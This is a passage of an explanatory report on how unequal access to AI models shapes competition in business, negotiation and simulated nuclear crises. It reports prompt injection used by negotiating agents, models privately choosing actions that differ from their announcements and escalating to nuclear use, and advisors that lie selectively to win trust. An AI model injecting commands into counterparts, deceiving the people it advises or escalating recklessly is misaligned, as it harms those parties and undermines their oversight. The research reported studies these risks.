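The same quality of help should soon be much cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $2,400 today would cost about $185 in a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year, which would bring the cost to between $240 and $480. AI chips deliver only 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, so much of the gain must come from better software, as it did with chess engines.

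But a firm competing with OpenAI needs to match what OpenAI will be using next year. Gundlach and colleagues also found that running the best models of the day became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Last year's quality does get cheaper, which helps most where that quality is good enough. Scarce computing power adds to the problem, and *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (Albergotti, 2026) linked this scarcity to OpenAI's own price structure.

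Free weights don't remove the cost of running a model either. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. At one byte per parameter, it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, as much as about 88 home graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each, whereas Stockfish runs on a laptop. Most users of the largest open models will therefore rent computing power, though they can choose between suppliers.

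### Export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions mainly limit how many large models Chinese companies can train and how many customers they can serve. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them. It is hard to tell how much of the American lead comes from the controls, because American companies also started with more money and experience.

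The US government has been less willing to restrict the models themselves. A rule published in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the government abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply.

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026, in a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) notes that the draft also covers chip design and large computing clusters. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or central government work.

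For most foreign users, the draft would change little at first. It covers running a restricted model on computers abroad, but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. A foreign bank could still send questions to a Chinese company's servers, but it might be unable to install a restricted model on its own. That matters if the questions are confidential. The supplier could also cut off access later, which it could not do if the bank had already downloaded the model.

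A larger risk is that Chinese companies stop publishing their best models. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scores about 11 points below Kimi K2.6, or roughly nine months of progress. If no other developer filled the gap, the open-weight models available to users everywhere would fall further behind closed ones, including for users in poor countries that neither government was trying to restrict.

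### Why the same model gives unequal advice

Two rivals with the same subscription can still get very different help, partly because one can afford more attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An older model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. That is more than twice the chance of a newer model that succeeds 30 percent of the time but gets only one attempt. The extra attempts help when the user can recognise a correct answer, for example by running code. They help much less when nobody can tell which of ten business plans is best. They also help less when the model keeps making the same mistake.

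Private data also matters, because a model that can read a company's customer records and past proposals can write a better offer than the same model working from a general description. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* found that 21 percent of weekly users at "frontier firms" use plugins, which can connect the model to company data and tools, compared with 9 percent at typical firms. Inside OpenAI the figure is 95 percent. For skills, which are reusable instructions for particular tasks, the figures are 19 percent at frontier firms and 3 percent at typical ones.

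According to Tokenfeed's summary of OpenAI's data, frontier firms (those at the 95th percentile of usage) use 3.5 times as much AI per worker as typical firms, up from twice as much a year earlier. This shows that use is becoming less equal, but not that heavy users get better results, since OpenAI selected these firms by usage.

OpenAI's researchers are perhaps the clearest case of unequal use. They work for the same company and presumably have access to much the same models, yet in August a researcher at the 90th percentile used them more than ten times as much as the median researcher. Some of the gap reflects different jobs, because OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers. Some of it is probably skill in dividing work among several agents and checking their results. Centaur chess players who knew their engines well had a similar advantage.

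### Does a lead of a few months matter?

The argument that access will soon become more equal is based on what open models can already do. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models profitable. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. If an open model already solves a firm's problems, the firm gains little from paying for a newer one.

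The opposing case is that a laboratory can use its lead to get further ahead. Mink argues that early access gives a laboratory time to develop better ways of working, and that a large budget lets it use them at scale. If the resulting research produces a better model, the laboratory starts the next round from a stronger position. The extreme case is the "intelligence explosion" that Fortune (2026) describes, in which AI systems improve faster than people can control them.

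There is now some evidence of a speed-up. According to The Rundown AI, METR, a group that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but the assessment had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had called many claims of acceleration credible but found it hard to tell how large the effect was.

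OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. In October, its agents completed 35 percent of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 percent in March, though researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate. In the six months before the September account, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks of that length.

If progress sped up, the same delay would leave followers further behind in ability. At 14 ECI points a year, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points. If progress ran 1.9 times as fast, the same lag would be a gap of more than 15 points.

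How far this can go depends on the work that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share p of research s times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 60 percent of research work four times as fast, research as a whole runs 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that 60 percent instantly, research would run only 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and says computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles disappear. Developers behind the leaders can also use AI in their own research, including open models only a few months old.

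The open-weight lag has grown only slightly so far, from an average of three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026. That is weak evidence that leads are compounding, but Epoch AI can compare only models with enough public test results, so its figures would miss a laboratory that was pulling away with an unreleased model. METR's estimate for Anthropic also came months after the period Epoch AI measured.

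## What happens when AI advises rivals in business, negotiation and war games?

A better AI model helps a firm only if the firm acts on the right parts of its advice, or lets the model act and the model acts well. Researchers have begun to test both cases, with some experiments in which people made the decisions themselves after receiving advice and others in which they delegated the decisions to the model.

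### Business advice in Kenya

The best evidence on business advice comes from an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave a random half of the owners a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp. The other half got a standard business guide, which almost nobody seems to have used.

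Over the next two months, the assistant had no measurable effect on average revenue and profit. But firms that had performed above the median gained about 15 percent, and the others lost about 8 percent. The loss and the difference between the groups are statistically significant, but the gain alone is not (p = 0.07). If a stronger shop earns 200 a month and a weaker one earns 100, these effects would change their earnings to 230 and 92, so the stronger shop would earn 2.5 times as much instead of twice as much. The version published later, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10 percent and describes the gain more cautiously.

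Early chess computers, by contrast, helped weaker players most. To find out why the assistant affected the two groups of owners differently, Otis and colleagues analysed the 4,810 messages that owners sent to it. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers, and a program trained on the messages could not predict which group an owner belonged to.

The average owner received about 24 suggestions, and weaker and stronger firms seem to have differed in which ones they followed. Among the weaker firms, 39 percent of those without the assistant reported discounts or advertising, and the assistant raised this share by 12 percentage points. The researchers explain in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, that such moves often cut margins and raised costs without bringing in enough new business. Stronger firms made more specific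 changes. One owner began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and another found a different power source for blackouts.

Suppose a good suggestion raises profit by 10 percent and a bad one lowers it by 10 percent. An owner who picks a good one 80 percent of the time gains an average of 6 percent per suggestion followed, while one who does so 40 percent of the time loses 2 percent. The gap widens as both follow more suggestions. Chess players mostly avoid this problem because the engine ranks the moves for them.

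This explanation is plausible but less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers found it by exploring the data afterwards. In February 2024, Otis and colleagues had attributed the losses to weaker firms asking for help with harder tasks, but their later analysis did not support this. Weaker firms may also have lacked the money to carry out better ideas. Presumably few of the 640 firms competed with each other, so the trial can't show whether the winners took customers from their rivals.

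Nobody seems to have repeated the trial yet. The nearest experiment is *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), in which students who practised with an AI tool scored 67.6 percent on their business plans, compared with 60.5 percent for a control group. With only 52 students, the result is barely significant (p = 0.047), and a good plan doesn't guarantee a profit. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) found that more people launched products alone after ChatGPT came out, but teams still had the best results. This also suggests uneven gains, but the study was not a randomised trial, and other things changed in the same years.

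### Advice or delegation in bargaining

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) directly compared advice with delegation. They had 243 people play a bargaining game in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. If a chip is worth 5 to its owner and 9 to another player, selling it to that player creates a joint gain of 4, and the price determines how the two split that gain.

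Each person played three games and got a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in each. An "advisor" suggested offers, a "coach" commented on offers the player had drafted, and a "delegate" made the offers itself. Players could also ignore the help and act alone.

Players liked the advisor best (44 percent) and the delegate much less (19 percent), but only access to the delegate significantly raised a group's total gain. The model's offers created more joint value than people's own offers in all three games. But when people made the final decision, they often changed or ignored the model's offers. Zhu and colleagues caution that they tested a single, simplified game and other kinds of negotiation might give different results.

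Delegation also helped people who didn't use it. Players who acted for themselves gained 21.6 percent more when others delegated, apparently because the delegates proposed better trades. In the chip game, a trade happens only if both players accept it, so good offers tend to help both. Rivals shouldn't expect the same benefit in a contest for a fixed prize, such as a chess match, where a better move for one player is worse for the other.

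### How much does a stronger negotiator gain?

The most realistic test of unequal negotiators is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Sixty-nine Anthropic employees each received $100 in December 2025 and told Claude, the company's model, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their AI agents then traded with each other without anyone approving individual deals, so the employees were delegating to AI rather than taking its advice.

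Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which is 12 to 13 percent of the average price of $20. Some of this advantage may come from finding more eager trading partners rather than bargaining better with the same ones.

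The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. That split could easily be chance, but a group this small could also hide a real preference. Someone who sells a bicycle once, through one agent, is even less likely to notice a bad price, because they can't compare two sets of results as these people could.

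Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 simulated negotiations between a buyer and a supplier. Only the buyer knew the demand for the product. The buyer got 37.9 percent of the joint gain when GPT-5.2 played both sides, but 35.2 percent when the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced it as buyer.

A weak model can do more damage by accepting a deal that loses money. The weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and none for the strongest. A firm could prevent most of these losses cheaply by using ordinary software to check the profit on every contract.

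Stronger models also achieved larger joint gains, with the strongest group reaching 98.9 percent of the possible total and the weakest 91.0 percent. But the strongest models took longer to agree, and all the models averaged about three rounds, while theory predicts 1.25. If each round of delay reduces the remaining value by 10 percent, a deal worth 100 in the first round is worth 81 in the third. That would matter with perishable goods, but two programs can exchange three offers in minutes.

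When models from different companies bargained, the more capable one did not reliably get the larger share. As a seller, Alibaba's best Qwen model kept 27 percent of the gain against the other companies' top models, while Google's kept 48 percent. The instructions mattered even more. Liang and Xu told each agent how much it would lose from delay, and this setting accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that their design could explain. A firm that needs a quick deal could therefore tell its agent to bargain as if there were plenty of time.

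Other studies disagree about whether stronger models bargain better. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that they did when haggling over price, and that the choice of model mattered more for the seller than for the buyer. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found that stronger models did no better. The models tended to stick to extreme offers whatever their bargaining position. Those results are probably out of date for today's models, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that scores higher on general tests will get better deals.

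### Knowing more and getting less

Knowing more about the position usually helps a chess player, but AI negotiators have often failed to use an information advantage. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) varied which side had full information. Claude Opus 4.7 agents reached deals that gave the buyer about 70 percent of the gain when only the seller had full information, and gave the seller about 65 percent when only the buyer had it. The less informed side also got the larger share with GPT-5.5 and three other models.

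*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) suggests a reason. Its agents could work out what the other side cared about, but the seller agents then conceded on those points without getting anything in return. A firm that gives its agent private data about a customer may therefore help the customer more than itself, unless it also tells the agent how to use the data.

### Better instructions for the same model

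Rivals with the same model can still get different results, as centaur chess players did with their engines. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a flat and a job. The final version of the study covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan.

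When the two sides were splitting a fixed amount, agents with friendly instructions reached more deals but got less from each. Suppose a friendly agent closes 90 percent of its negotiations and gets 50 from each deal, while a tough one closes 70 percent and gets 60. The friendly agent averages 45 per negotiation and the tough one 42. In negotiations over several issues, where both sides could gain, friendly agents came out ahead overall.

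The winning entry combined ordinary negotiation planning with techniques specific to AI. Some of these have no human equivalent, such as prompt injection, which hides commands in a message so that the other side's model obeys them. This makes delegating a negotiation to an AI riskier than taking its advice, because a person who reads the message can ignore the command.

In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales. But the employees described what they wanted in an interview of under ten minutes, while Vaccaro and colleagues' participants tested and revised their instructions over several days. Large companies can afford to test and revise instructions for thousands of contracts. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. A small supplier may face such an agent with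 no advisor of its own.

Both sides can remove the access gap by sharing an advisor. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) tests a neutral model that talks to each side in confidence and then proposes a new agreement, which takes effect only if both accept. Since either side can refuse, neither should end up with a deal it likes less. Competing landlords also shared rent software, but their tenants had no veto.

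### Simulated nuclear crises

Most experiments on conflict have had AI models make the decisions rather than advise people. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models play eight invented countries in a war game. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all the models tended to escalate suddenly, sometimes to nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback escalated the most. In another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario.

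In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which two newer models led rival nuclear powers. Every turn, each model announced what it would do and then privately chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened all-out strikes or went further | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
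| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins exclude games between two copies of the same model. Each percentage covers only 14 appearances, so one game changes it by about seven points. Three appearances ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated its already extreme action.

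GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the scenario. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. Several opponents had learned to expect restraint before GPT-5.2 attacked near the end. The deadline may not fully explain the change, because the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes. Still, a government that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have badly misjudged it. It would also have concluded that Claude was the better strategist, although GPT-5.2 beat Claude in all three of their games with deadlines.

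No model made even a small concession in any of the 21 games. Payne suggests that training may make conceding harder to learn than escalating, or that the models treated conceding as a risk to their reputation. The setup may also have discouraged concessions, since every game ended with a winner and no real people could die.

These models played leaders, and a model that advises a leader might behave differently. A person could also reject its advice. In Zhu and colleagues' bargaining game, people changed the model's suggestions, usually towards what people do without help. That habit could be valuable in a crisis, but it gives less protection if the leader has only minutes to decide or the advisor never mentions a concession as an option. To measure the risk from advice, researchers would have to give some human teams an AI advisor and others none, and compare how far each escalates.

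### When some of the advisors lie

All of this assumes that the advisor is trying to help, and a person who knows less than the advisor may be unable to tell whether it is. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes studying this by giving chess players an advisor that may secretly be trying to make them lose. An honest advisor can also struggle to earn trust, because the best move can look strange to a weaker player and a liar can copy anything an honest advisor says.

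Volunteers have tried a version of this with human advisors. In each game, a weak player faced a chess program and took advice from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make the player lose. The first player won, but afterwards thought there was a 70 percent chance that one of the liars was the honest advisor. The liars had given mostly good advice to earn trust, and one talked the player out of a mistake that the honest advisor had recommended. Later the player rejected a sound sacrifice from the honest advisor because it seemed suspicious.

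The second player was a beginner and lost. When time was short, a liar recommended capturing a rook. The honest advisor called the move a terrible blunder, but the player made it at once, and it was the decisive mistake. After the game, the player was sure that the advisor who had recommended the capture was a liar. Two games are very weak evidence, and the beginner also struggled with chess notation, but they show that a player can lose by trusting a liar once and can win without knowing whom to trust.

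The number of chances to deceive also matters. A player who spots each harmful suggestion 95 percent of the time has only a 36 percent chance of spotting all of 20 such suggestions. A deceptive advisor that waits for the right moment needs fewer chances, because one move can decide a game.

Liars can also win trust by choosing when to lie. In seven experiments with two competing advisers, one adviser told the truth while it was the client's favourite and lied when the client favoured its competitor. This strategy won over more people than constant honesty did.

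People may be especially inclined to follow a machine. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) found that people distrust experts who never change their advice, because they seem biased, and experts who do change it, because they seem ignorant. People followed the advice considerably more often when it came from an algorithm, which helps if the algorithm is right. In the same experiments, people who had their own information used it to filter out wrong advice, which a beginner at chess can rarely do.

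AI advice can also make people less aware of what they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who saw AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for correct answers did not fully reverse this, but it made them overrule the AI more often and answer more accurately. Competitors with a lot at stake may therefore check advice more carefully than volunteers in an unpaid experiment, at least when they know enough to recognise a mistake.
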